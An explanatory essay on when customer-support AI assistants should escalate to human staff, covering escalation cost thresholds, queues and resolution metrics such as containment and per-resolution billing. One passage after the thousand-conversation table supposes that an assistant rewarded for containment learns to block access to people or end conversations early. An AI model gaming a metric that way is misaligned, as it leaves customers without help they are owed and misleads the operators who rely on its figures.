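An assistant can't tell from a customer's anger which answer failed, or whether the customer has tried any. Persistence isn't a much better signal. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests assistants with simulated customers, one of whom keeps talking after the assistant has given its decision. Where the rules allowed escalation in some form, 31% of this customer's conversations ended in a handoff, compared with 4% for a neutral customer. Graders marked 152 of the persistent customer's 179 handoffs as wrong. In those cases, the models had mistaken the customer's persistence for a sign that they couldn't help.

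Rephrasing is somewhat more informative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) lists it among four kinds of negative feedback, alongside pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the reply left out. All four mean the last reply fell short. But a customer who rewords a question usually thinks the assistant misread it, and may be right.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. About half contained some friction, defined broadly as anything that slows the user down. When users reworded their request, they still made at least some progress in about 80% of cases, so handing over at the first rewording would usually be too soon. Users who corrected a factual error did well 77% of the time, perhaps because they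 gave the assistant new information.

The best evidence that the answers have failed is a list of steps the customer has tried, because the assistant can compare it with the list of answers that fit the problem. XYEval, by Wu and colleagues, reproduces a phone support conversation from τ²-Bench in which a customer whose picture messages won't send demands a transfer. The assistant notes that it hasn't yet checked the carrier settings, Wi-Fi calling or the messaging app's permissions, and takes the customer through all three. Nothing helps, and the customer demands a transfer again. This time the assistant notes in its private reasoning that it has exhausted the standard steps, and it hands the case over.

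The customer was equally insistent both times, so an emotion detector would have treated the two demands alike. Wu and colleagues describe the ending as a concession to that insistence, and the reasoning does mention it, but the difference between the two demands was the list.

Records of earlier contacts are valuable because they don't depend on how the customer writes. Even "still not working" is informative when it is the second contact about the same parcel, although the assistant has to check what the customer did. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues left detection across several calls from the same user for future work.

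### Do assistants suggest steps the customer has ruled out?

Some models repeat themselves. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) found that GPT-4o sometimes asked a shopper the same questions until it reached the 20-turn limit, even though it had access to the whole conversation. The Gemini models in the study didn't do this, and the Claude models did it in only one of the test settings. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) includes a troubleshooting assistant that asks again about a check the user has already answered, although the answer ("it feels somewhat awkward to operate") was vague enough that asking again was arguably fair.

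Replies become more redundant as a conversation gets longer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) measured how much of each reply was redundant. When the user added no new information, the share rose from 44% at the fourth turn to 59% at the twelfth. When the user did add information, the share started at 36% but still reached 77%, because the models, like an assistant with no standard answers left, eventually ran out of new things to say.

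None of these studies counts how often current support assistants suggest a step that the customer has just reported trying. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Several of its 991 questions from Reddit describe repairs that had already failed, and the six models tested, including GPT-5.4, often gave generic computer troubleshooting that left out the critical next action. The scoring covered correctness, completeness, practicality and safety, but not whether the advice repeated what the person had done. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) does score voice assistants on avoiding repetition and remembering earlier turns, but only as part of a broader rating of whether the conversation moves forward.

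*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) provides the only direct tally, which covers just ten failures on simulated phone support tasks. In four the assistant never tried the right fix, in four it ran out of turns, in one it transferred the customer too early, and in one it got stuck in a loop. This suggests that loops do occur but are not the usual failure. However, simulated customers rarely arrive after a week of failed attempts, and the missing parcel suggests that customers who do are the most likely to trigger a loop.

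Telling the assistant not to repeat itself may not work. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small models and found that 31% of their failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same attempt. An instruction not to repeat made no difference. Deleting the failed action from the model's context led to more repetition than any other approach, because it returned the model to the same context that had produced the mistake. The paper concludes that the context after a failure has to contain something new other than the failed action.

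Larger models giving advice to people may behave differently. If the finding carries over, an assistant should note what a failed step revealed instead of just naming the step. "Don't suggest asking the neighbors" mentions the neighbors to the model again, while "The parcel isn't at any nearby address, and the form has gone unanswered since Thursday" gives it facts to reason from. Before the model chooses an article, the operator's software can also remove those the customer has already worked through. If none of the remaining articles fit, that signals that the standard answers have run out.

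## When to stop answering: costs, probabilities and a threshold

These signals usually give the assistant only a rough probability that its next answer will work, so the operator has to decide how low that probability can fall before a person should take over.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from two costs. A handover costs a fixed amount of staff time. A wrong answer costs more than that, and a right answer costs nothing. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, answering costs (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong answer on average. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

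cost of a handover < (1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of a handover ÷ cost of a wrong answer).

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%. An assistant with a 60% chance of being right should hand over, because answering would cost, on average, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times as much as a handover. At 90% it should answer, because the average cost is only 0.4 times that of a handover.

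DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested language models on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, not on support conversations. But the derivation depends only on a probability and two costs, so it also applies to support. There, a wrong answer is one that leaves the problem unsolved, and the customer often ends up with a person anyway. In that case, its cost is the delay plus the handover. A cost ratio of four to one means the delay is three times as bad as the handover, and a ratio of two to one, which gives a threshold of 50%, means they are equally bad.

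### When the assistant is too sure of itself

The assistant has to compare the threshold with its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the assistant overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points. When its true chance is 66%, it believes the figure is 76% and answers, so its effective threshold is 65%. An assistant that underestimates its chances by 10 points has an effective threshold of 85% and hands over cases it should have kept.

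A small bias in the probability estimate does little harm, because it changes the decision only when answering and handing over are almost equally good. If conversations were spread evenly across all probabilities of a correct answer, and a wrong answer did as much harm as four handovers, 10 points of overconfidence would raise the average harm per conversation by about 2%, and 20 points would raise it by about 9%. Real conversations aren't spread evenly, and overconfidence does more harm if many of them fall just below the threshold.

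A bias that varies by topic is harder to correct. An assistant might be overconfident about refunds and underconfident about passwords, yet look well calibrated on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate one for each class of case. A shop could set one threshold for refunds and another for passwords. It should also measure the threshold its model follows in practice, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models that behaved as if their thresholds were anywhere from 53% to above 90%.

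### What a failed attempt does to the odds

Suppose a shop's standard answers cover 80% of problems like this customer's. If they cover the problem, each answer independently has a 90% chance of working. If they don't, none works. The first answer therefore works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is above a threshold of 50%, so the assistant should give it.

Now suppose the customer carries out the step properly and still has the problem. Either the answers cover the problem but this one failed, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or they don't cover it, which had a probability of 0.20. The chance that they cover it is now 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or about 29%, so the next answer works with probability 0.29 × 0.9, or about 0.26. The assistant should therefore hand over after one properly completed step fails.

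Usually, though, the assistant knows only that the customer reports a failure. Suppose 30% of customers who receive a step don't carry it out. A customer with a covered problem then reports failure with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while a customer with an uncovered problem always does. After a reported failure, the chance that the answers cover the problem is (0.8 × 0.37) ÷ (0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2), or about 60%. The next answer works with probability 0.54, which is just above the threshold, so the assistant should keep going.

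The 30% is the share of all customers given the step who skip it, including those whose problem then goes away. Among customers who report a failure, about 60% skipped the step, because most of those who carried it out have nothing to report. If only 30% of the customers reporting a failure had skipped it, the next answer would work with probability 0.40 and the assistant should hand over.

The 0.54 also applies only if the customer carries out the next step. If 30% of customers skip that one too, the chance that the next message solves the problem is only 0.38. Helping someone complete a step may therefore be more useful than choosing a better one.

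The gap widens with a second attempt. The next answer works about 3% of the time after two genuine failures, but about 32% of the time after two unchecked reports of failure, assuming that skipping one step doesn't make a customer more or less likely to skip the next. A limit of two attempts would treat both groups of customers the same way.

These inputs are invented, and the decision depends on them. If the shop's answers covered 95% of such problems, the next answer would still have a 59% chance of working after one genuine failure, and the assistant should try again. An operator can't set a sensible rule without some idea of what share of problems its answers cover.

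### What it is worth to ask

Finding out which case the assistant is in is useful because it should answer in one and hand over in the other. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of people's time and a handover takes five, which again gives a threshold of 50%. After an unchecked report of failure, another answer has a 46% chance of being wrong, so answering is the better choice and wastes 4.6 minutes on average.

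Suppose instead that the assistant first asks what happened and gets a reliable reply. About 60% of the time, the customer hasn't done the step. Helping them do it works with probability 0.72, so the expected loss is 2.8 minutes. The other 40% of the time, the customer did the step and it failed, so the assistant hands over, with a loss of five minutes. The average loss is 3.7 minutes, so the question is worth asking if it takes less than about a minute.

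Decision analysts call this the value of information. *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies it to repairing devices and values an observation by its effect on later actions. A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the reply. For the missing parcel, looking up the form takes almost no effort and gives a more reliable answer than asking the customer.

### Older versions of the same rule

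*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the threshold to Chow, who showed in 1957 that if declining to predict has a fixed cost, the best policy is to predict when confidence exceeds a threshold and decline otherwise. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag state the rule as predicting only when confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining. This is the formula above with the cost of a wrong answer set to one.

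Often nobody can quantify the harm of a wrong answer. Selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, instead uses two measurements. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. An assistant that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a curve that plots the two against each other and credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). An operator can pick a point on this curve without quantifying harm.

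Limited staffing can make that choice for the operator. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that when a model must answer at least a given share of cases, the best policy is still a threshold, set by the required share. If staff can take 200 of the day's 1,000 conversations, the assistant should hand over the 200 in which it is least likely to succeed. If that puts the cutoff at a 60% chance of success, when costs alone would have put it at 75%, the shop is acting as if a handover cost 1.6 times what it pays its staff for one.

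The theory so far treats declining as the end of the matter, but in support somebody then has to deal with the customer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, in which a model also considers how good the next decision-maker is. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If it considered only its own confidence, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this melanoma, the model should make the call itself. Madras and colleagues proved that the older theory is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

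Mozannar and Sontag show that if only accuracy matters, the best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also point out that the expert may have information the model lacks. A deliveries worker, for example, can phone the depot.

### Whether the person will do better

Staff costs fit easily into this version. If the person solves the problem with probability q, a handover costs the staff time plus (1 − q) × the cost of a wrong answer. The threshold becomes

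q − (cost of a handover ÷ cost of a wrong answer).

If the person always succeeds, this is the same as the original rule. At the four-to-one ratio, the threshold falls from 75% to 55% if the person succeeds 80% of the time, and to zero if the person succeeds only 25% of the time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count only labor as the cost of a handover, which amounts to assuming that the person gets it right. An earlier paper on repairs, *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995), makes the same assumption openly. It includes calling service as an option and describes the expert as "guaranteed to be able to repair the device", which may be optimistic.

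The failed attempts are also evidence about whether the person can help. If a first-line worker has the same help articles as the assistant, the worker's chances have fallen for the same reason as the assistant's. Suppose both have a 10% chance of solving the missing parcel case, while the deliveries team has a 90% chance but costs 1.5 times as much as a first-line worker. If a first-line handover costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 4, another standard answer costs 3.6 on average. A transfer to the first-line worker costs 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, and a transfer to the deliveries team costs 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers this kind of problem, with several experts whose costs vary by case. For a shop, choosing the right team can matter more than setting the threshold exactly.

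### Queues

A handover also takes longer when the queue for an operator is longer. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, studied VoiceDialer, which routed calls at Microsoft by recognizing the name a caller spoke. It succeeded on 45% of calls. It allowed at most four steps, or a set number of mistakes, before an operator took over. Horvitz and Paek used records of about 60,000 calls to build models that predict how a call will end and how long it will take. In their simulated policy, the system transfers a caller as soon as joining the queue is predicted to be quicker than continuing with the system.

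In a simplified version of the decision, another attempt takes t minutes and works with probability p. If it fails, the caller joins the queue anyway, and getting help that way takes w minutes. Trying again takes t + (1 − p) × w minutes on average, so an immediate transfer is quicker when p is below t ÷ w. For a two-minute attempt, the threshold is 50% if the queue takes four minutes and 10% if it takes twenty. The simulations follow this pattern, as the policy gave early transfers to all the callers who had eventually asked for an operator when there was no wait, and to fewer of them as the wait grew.

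By this formula, a customer whose next answer has a 72% chance of working should stay with the assistant if the queue takes more than about three minutes. If the chance is only 2%, the customer should join the queue unless it takes more than 100 minutes. When staff are short, the assistant should therefore keep more of the customers it is likely to help, but it should still usually hand over those whose answers have run out, provided that a person can help them.

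Horvitz and Paek assume that one transfer doesn't noticeably lengthen the queue. That is fair for a single call, but a new threshold affects every call. For this reason, an earlier paper, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004), combined predictions of failed calls with a model of the call center.

Long queues can also generate more calls. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines Missouri's call centers for SNAP, the American food assistance program, where applicants must complete an interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, but they needed the benefit and called again. The paper shows that the usual staffing formula recommends too few staff in this situation because it assumes that people who hang up won't call back. A shoe shop's customers can buy their next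 pair elsewhere, but a customer who is owed a refund is in much the same position as the applicants. Raising the threshold at a busy desk can therefore lengthen the queue by more than the number of added transfers suggests.

### What delay costs

Time spent with a failing assistant may be worse than the same time spent waiting in a quiet queue. Horvitz and Paek's fuller model weights the two separately, and the weight for time with the assistant can depend on the number of errors as well as the minutes. Some callers also leave before the system makes its next decision. In VoiceDialer's records, 13% hung up.

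Delay can also make the eventual handover less useful, as the Taobao researchers found when staff took over conversations with frustrated customers. Suppose two more failed attempts annoy a customer enough to cut a staff member's chance of success from 90% to 70%. At the four-to-one ratio, the threshold then falls from 65% to 45%, so the rule favors a handover less because the assistant delayed it. An assistant that looks only one turn ahead won't account for this effect. Counting the damage to a later handover as part of the cost of a failed answer corrects this by raising the threshold early in the conversation, when a transfer can do the most good.

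### Who pays

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have the same person bear both costs. In customer support, the operator pays the staff, but the customer bears much of the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a handover costs the shop $5. A wrong answer costs the shop $8 in repeat contacts and lost business, and costs the customer $12 in time and trouble. Counting both the shop's and the customer's costs, the threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Counting only the shop's, it is 1 − 5/8, or about 38%. The customer whose standard answer has a 54% chance of being right gets a person under the first calculation and another standard answer under the second.

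Counting only the customer's time would be no better. The customer with the missing parcel would then have gone to the deliveries team on the first Monday, because the team replies within a day and the standard advice is to wait two days. The shop would have paid staff to look for parcels that were with a neighbor.

Even an operator that cares only about its own money has reason to avoid wrong answers, because they drive customers away. Horvitz and Paek include the loss of a caller who hangs up among the organization's costs. But if the operator's records count a customer who gives up as one it has helped, a wrong answer that drives someone away appears to cost nothing. The recorded cost of a wrong answer can then fall below the cost of a handover, which puts the threshold below zero and makes an assistant that never hands over look cheapest.

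## What counts as resolved, and how the count rewards closing too early

Whether a customer who gives up counts as a success depends on what the operator measures. The simplest measure is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. Operators can compute it from a record of transfers alone, but it counts a customer who gave up the same as one who got an answer. *Resolution rate optimization*, the vendor Ada's guide for companies that use its support assistant, makes this point with the example of a customer who got frustrated and gave up.

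Deflection is the number of contacts that staff would have had to handle if an assistant or a help article hadn't dealt with them first. The operator can't count calls that never came, so it has to estimate their number. A customer who gives up also counts as deflected.

The resolution rate is the share of conversations that count as solved under a stated rule, and the rule can be very loose. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers inside the American tax agency (the IRS), describes a measure the IRS planned to introduce by October 2026. The measure adds the calls and chats that staff answered to the paper cases they closed, and presents the total as a percentage of inquiries resolved. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objected that reaching an agent or a bot doesn't mean the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

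First-contact resolution is the share of problems solved in a single contact. It accounts for the customer's effort, but the operator still needs a way to know whether the problem is solved. It can also penalize a good transfer. In the missing parcel case, the better reply leads to an email from the deliveries team the next day, and a shop that counts this email as a second contact will record a failure.

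Repeat contact means that a customer comes back about the same problem within a set period. It is useful because it depends on what happens after the conversation. But customers who give up don't come back either, so a low rate can mean either that the answers worked or that people stopped asking.

### A thousand conversations

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations. It passes 300 to staff and resolves 400, and the other 300 end with the customer still stuck. The containment rate is 70%, but the assistant has resolved only 40%.

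The operator then changes the assistant to hand over half of the unsolved cases. Containment falls to 55%, but 150 people who used to get nothing now reach someone who may be able to help. If staff solve 80% of the cases they receive, 120 more customers get their problems solved. The table compares this change with two others.

| What the assistant does | Reach staff | Solved by assistant | End unsolved with assistant | Containment | Solved by anyone |
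|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original behavior | 300 | 400 | 300 | 70% | 640 |
| Hands over half of the unsolved cases | 450 | 400 | 150 | 55% | 760 |
| Keeps half of the cases it used to hand over, and solves none of them | 150 | 400 | 450 | 85% | 520 |
| Solves 100 more of the unsolved cases | 300 | 500 | 200 | 70% | 740 |

Containment is the share of conversations that end without a handover to a person. The assistant with the highest containment may help the fewest people. An operator can reach 85% containment without improving any answers, by making it hard to find a way to reach a person or by ending conversations early. If the operator also rewards the assistant for containment in training, the assistant may learn to do these things on its own.

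In the last row, the assistant helps 100 more customers who would otherwise have given up. The containment rate doesn't change, because it already included them. An operator that watches only this rate has no reason to pay for the improvement.

The example depends on staff being able to help. If they could solve only 10% of the extra cases, 150 more transfers would help 15 people and lengthen the queue for everyone else. Containment is also a reasonable measure when few customers leave with their problem unsolved, because it is then close to the true resolution rate. But an operator can't tell from the containment rate how many customers leave that way.

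### What Intercom and Zendesk count

Vendors that charge per resolution have to define the term precisely enough to bill for it. Intercom charges $0.99 for most customer service outcomes from its assistant, Fin, at most once per conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules as of August 2026. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer, and assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help.

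According to Sher, if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges for it. If Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, Intercom charges nothing. But if Fin hands over because the operator's procedure ends in a handoff, Intercom charges $0.99, reasoning that Fin did what the operator wanted.

Some of the finer rules favor the operator. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period.

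One of Intercom's rules is hard to defend. An operator can set Fin to collect information before it transfers a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying when Fin asks for details, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This seems to contradict Sher's general statement that Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person at any point.

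On the first Monday, the customer with the missing parcel gets three sensible suggestions. The parcel is still missing when the customer leaves to ask the neighbors, but the conversation counts as a confirmed resolution if the customer first types "ok thanks" and as an assumed resolution if they type nothing.

Zendesk, another large maker of support software, has a stricter test. Since May 18, 2026, it has sorted conversations into tiers. In an "assisted escalation", the assistant does some of the work before a person finishes the case. If the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for anything else, the software waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to judge whether the conversation resolved the request. Conversations that pass are "verified resolutions" and those that fail are "contained resolutions". Only verified resolutions count against the operator's paid allowance.

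This handles some silent customers better than Intercom's rule, because a plainly useless answer should fail the check. But the language model judges the text of the conversation, which doesn't show whether the parcel came. The shop's first reply was relevant and accurate, so it could easily pass. A waiting period is also only useful if it is longer than the answer needs to work. Here the 72 hours would run out on Thursday, five days before the customer wrote in again, and the standard advice was to wait for 48 of those hours.

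The May update also changed the resolution rate that operators see on their dashboards, and here the new rule is looser. As Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains, the old rate was

verified resolutions ÷ all conversations,

and the new one is

(contained resolutions + verified resolutions) ÷ all conversations.

Zendesk warns operators that their rate may go up. In the example of 1,000 conversations, if the language model judged every case correctly, the rate would rise from 40% to 70% with no change in the assistant. That 70% is the same as the containment rate, because when every conversation includes a real request, the new formula gives the share that didn't go to staff.

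Zendesk says it made the change because operators want to see all the work their assistants do. The dashboard shows the two tiers separately, so anyone can still work out the old rate. However, Zendesk is also applying the new definitions to up to two years of past conversations, so an operator's chart may show higher past rates than it did in April, with no jump to mark the change.

That same month, Zendesk had criticized other vendors for counting conversations as resolved merely because they ended. In one of its examples, a customer asks about a refund and learns only that refunds take five to seven business days. Under the new formula, a conversation like that can fail the language model's check and cost the operator nothing, yet still raise the operator's reported resolution rate.

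Ada ends an idle web chat after 24 hours, a shorter wait than Zendesk's. Its software then assesses whether the assistant's part in the conversation was relevant, accurate, safe and contained, meaning that the conversation did not go to a person. As soon as the assistant hands a case over, Ada marks it "Not Resolved". Passing the missing-parcel case to the deliveries team would therefore score the same as giving a wrong answer.

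That is fair for a measure of automation, and Ada tells operators not to expect 100%. It becomes a problem if a manager uses the rate to judge how well the assistant serves customers. Rates from different periods may also not be comparable, because Ada began phasing in a new assessment on November 10, 2026, and expects some operators' rates to rise and others' to fall. The new assessment leaves spam and bare greetings out of the total, while Zendesk's formula includes conversations that are only small talk. If 100 of the 1,000 conversations were bare greetings and the assistant solved 400 of the others, leaving out the greetings would raise the rate from 40% to 44%.

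### How many people leave without a word

The treatment of silence matters only if many customers leave without saying they still need help. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful measurement of this, taken from chats in which customers type a question and wait for a human worker to become free. The system records that a customer left if they close the app while waiting, but not if they just put the phone down, so it later assigns a worker to write to someone who is no longer there.

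The resulting record contains only a question from the customer and one or more replies from the worker. A customer who got what they needed from the reply but didn't say thank you leaves the same record. According to Castellanos and colleagues, companies assume all of these customers were served.

Across 17 companies, 3% to 70% of conversations were ambiguous in this way, with an average of 22%. Some of these customers did get help, so the figures are an upper bound on silent abandonment. The paper's abstract, however, gives the range as the share who abandoned silently.

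To separate the two groups, the researchers labeled 650 ambiguous conversations from an American telecommunications company by hand and used them to build a classifier. They then ran it on the company's roughly 330,000 conversations from May 2017. The company had recorded 5.1% of its customers as abandoning the queue. Using the classifier, the researchers estimated the true figure at 17.7%, which means that 71.3% of the people who abandoned did so silently. The classifier makes some mistakes, but the 650 hand-labeled conversations alone would give a similar share, about 69%, so the result is fairly solid for this company.

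The company also underestimated how long people had waited before leaving. The customers it knew about had left after 7.3 minutes on average. The average was 15.9 minutes with the silent customers included, who had received the worst service and were missing from the records.

These customers left before anyone had answered them, and none were talking to a chatbot. A chatbot replies in seconds, so customers who leave without saying anything have at least seen an answer, and for many of them it will have worked. The 71.3% therefore isn't a usable estimate for chatbots. Phone menus are a closer comparison, because a caller who hangs up may have heard what they needed or may have given up. Castellanos and colleagues cite a 2019 study that estimated from call lengths that 17% of callers had abandoned the menu.

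The difficulty of interpreting silence does carry over to chatbots, and it is worse there. In the telecommunications company's chats, a reader could usually tell from the text whether the customer was still there. When a chatbot gives a plausible answer and the customer leaves, the text may be identical whether or not the answer worked.

### Is it better to pay by outcome?

The main alternative is to pay by volume, such as per message or conversation. A vendor paid this way earns as much from a useless reply as from a good one, and if it charges by the message, it earns more when the customer has to ask again. A vendor paid by the resolution loses money on at least some of its failures. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* says that Zendesk's pricing, which charges for verified resolutions, brings the vendor's interests closer to the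 operator's.

There is also a decent argument for counting some silent customers as helped, because people rarely report that an answer worked. One user on Intercom's forum thought their company's confirmed resolution rate had risen from 15% to almost 30% after they turned on a feature that lets Fin draw on past support conversations. If a third of the 400 customers helped in the example said so, a vendor paid only for confirmed resolutions would be paid for 133 of them and not for the other 267. The assistant's true resolution rate is 40%, but counting only confirmed cases would put it at 13%, and counting every silent customer as helped would put it at 70%.

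But the operator then pays for failures too. Under Intercom's rules, if all 300 stuck customers leave after an answer and never return to the chat, the bill is 700 × $0.99 = $693, of which $297 is for people who got no help. If Fin detects frustration in half of the 300 and hands them over, Intercom earns $148.50 less. If the operator's procedures call for those same 150 handovers, Intercom still earns the full $693. An advantage of charging for planned handoffs is that the vendor earns as much from transferring a customer as from letting them leave.

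The incentive to close conversations too early doesn't prove bad conduct. Sher advises operators to set up rules that make Fin hand over frustrated customers, even though each handover costs Intercom money.

The refund for returning customers offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only when the customer comes back to the same conversation. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but many customers who don't get the help they need from the chatbot probably phone, email or go to a competitor. Under its earlier rules, Zendesk also counted a customer's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions.

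Charging by the resolution can also give the operator a reason to delay helping. The user bosbeest (2025), who works for a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks, describes this problem in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. When a venue's equipment broke down with visitors in line, Fin sometimes sent a list of completely wrong steps. If staff stepped in before the customer had asked for a person, Intercom counted the conversation as Fin's resolution. To avoid the charge, staff had to watch a stressed customer work through the wrong steps first. During a server outage, every quick reply from staff cost the company about a dollar.

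According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop operators from cheating. Otherwise, an operator could wait for Fin to give a correct answer, have a worker add a line, and never pay. That is a real risk, though another forum user suggested a less harmful defense: checking accounts where staff step in unusually often. An Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment and passed the complaint on. The rule was still in place in August 2026, with an exception for cases where Fin has said it doesn't have an answer.

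Paying by outcome is probably still better than paying by volume, but how much better depends on what counts as an outcome. When a customer doesn't reply to an answer, Zendesk's check gives the vendor some reason to care about the answer's quality, while Intercom's assumed resolution gives it much less.

### Companies that changed course

The clearest reversal over deflection came at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders answering phones.

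The bank withdrew the cuts in August. It told reporters that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank admitted calls had risen.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If weekly calls to the bank rose by 3,000 and the bot handled 2,000 of them, the bot saved staff 2,000 calls, but they still had 1,000 more than before. The bank needed to know how many calls would reach its staff, which a deflection figure doesn't measure. The case is good evidence that deflection is a poor basis for cutting jobs, but it doesn't show how many callers the bot had failed.

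Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example but a weaker one. In 2024 it announced that its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told Bloomberg the company had given cost too much weight and quality had suffered. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

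This was a change of emphasis more than a retreat. The new scheme had two freelance agents at that point, and Klarna described itself as "still AI-first". The chatbot also doesn't seem to have been too slow to pass customers to a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found that it recited the documentation and then quickly handed him over. Klarna also told CX Dive that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. That would be strong evidence in the chatbot's favor if the figure includes customers who came back by phone or email.

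Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will have rehired people for similar work. It adds that the wider economy influenced most of the recent cuts.

### Finding out whether the problem went away

An operator can count resolved conversations more accurately by tracking repeat contact across every channel. Suppose 150 of the 300 stuck customers contact the company again within a month, 40 through the chat and 110 by phone or email. If the operator checks only the chat, it will count 660 of the 700 contained conversations as resolved. If it checks every channel, it will count 550. The true number is 400, because the 550 still includes the 150 stuck customers who gave up.

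To do this, the operator has to recognize the same customer in each channel and decide whether the second contact concerns the same problem. The IRS avoids the second task with a cruder rule. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes a measure that counts a phone call or office visit as resolved if the taxpayer makes no other call or visit within 90 days. The first call therefore counts as unresolved if the taxpayer calls again in the third month about something unrelated, and as resolved if the taxpayer gives up. A shorter period would catch fewer unrelated calls but miss more failures that show up late. The Taobao researchers used seven days, one day too short to catch the customer with the parcel.

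Audits can find some of the people who gave up. A reviewer takes a random sample of contained conversations and checks what happened to each problem. If 300 of the 700 were unsolved, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of the true 43%. The reviewer has to look beyond the transcript, for example at whether the carrier delivered the parcel or the shop paid the refund. For a question like "How do I change my password?", the account records may show whether the password changed. Sometimes no record exists, and the reviewer has to ask the customer.

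Audits take staff time, but a few hundred cases can be enough for a useful estimate. Castellanos and colleagues labeled 650 conversations and used them to estimate abandonment for a whole month. An operator could test Zendesk's language model the same way, by sampling verified resolutions and finding out how many customers still had the problem. Ada lets operators mark a classification as wrong and uses this feedback to improve its model, but the conversation keeps its original label, so an operator that wants a corrected rate has to calculate it separately.

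An organization can use a follow-up survey to ask customers directly whether their problem was resolved. The IRS, for instance, asks taxpayers whether their needs were met and whether the contact will make another one unnecessary. Older research by the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that almost 40% of callers felt one call hadn't fully resolved their problem, which the IRS couldn't have learned by counting answered calls.

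Surveys are a weak measure because most people ignore them. Ada's *Performance reports* defines customer satisfaction as the share of rated conversations with a positive rating, so it leaves out customers who don't respond. Suppose that 20% of the 400 customers the assistant helped answer a survey, but only 5% of the 300 it failed do. The operator gets 80 replies from the first group and 15 from the second, and concludes that the assistant solved 84% of the contained cases instead of 57%. If angry customers are more likely to reply, the operator will underestimate the share solved.

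The timing of a survey also matters. If it appears when the chat closes, the customer with the missing parcel won't have spoken to the neighbors yet. A message a week later asking "Did your parcel arrive?" would get a more useful answer, and a "no" could reopen the case. In a January 2025 comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one operator said the software had been closing tickets because customers had viewed an article, and that customers were upset to learn that their problem was supposedly solved. The operator began sending them a message to ask whether that was what they wanted.

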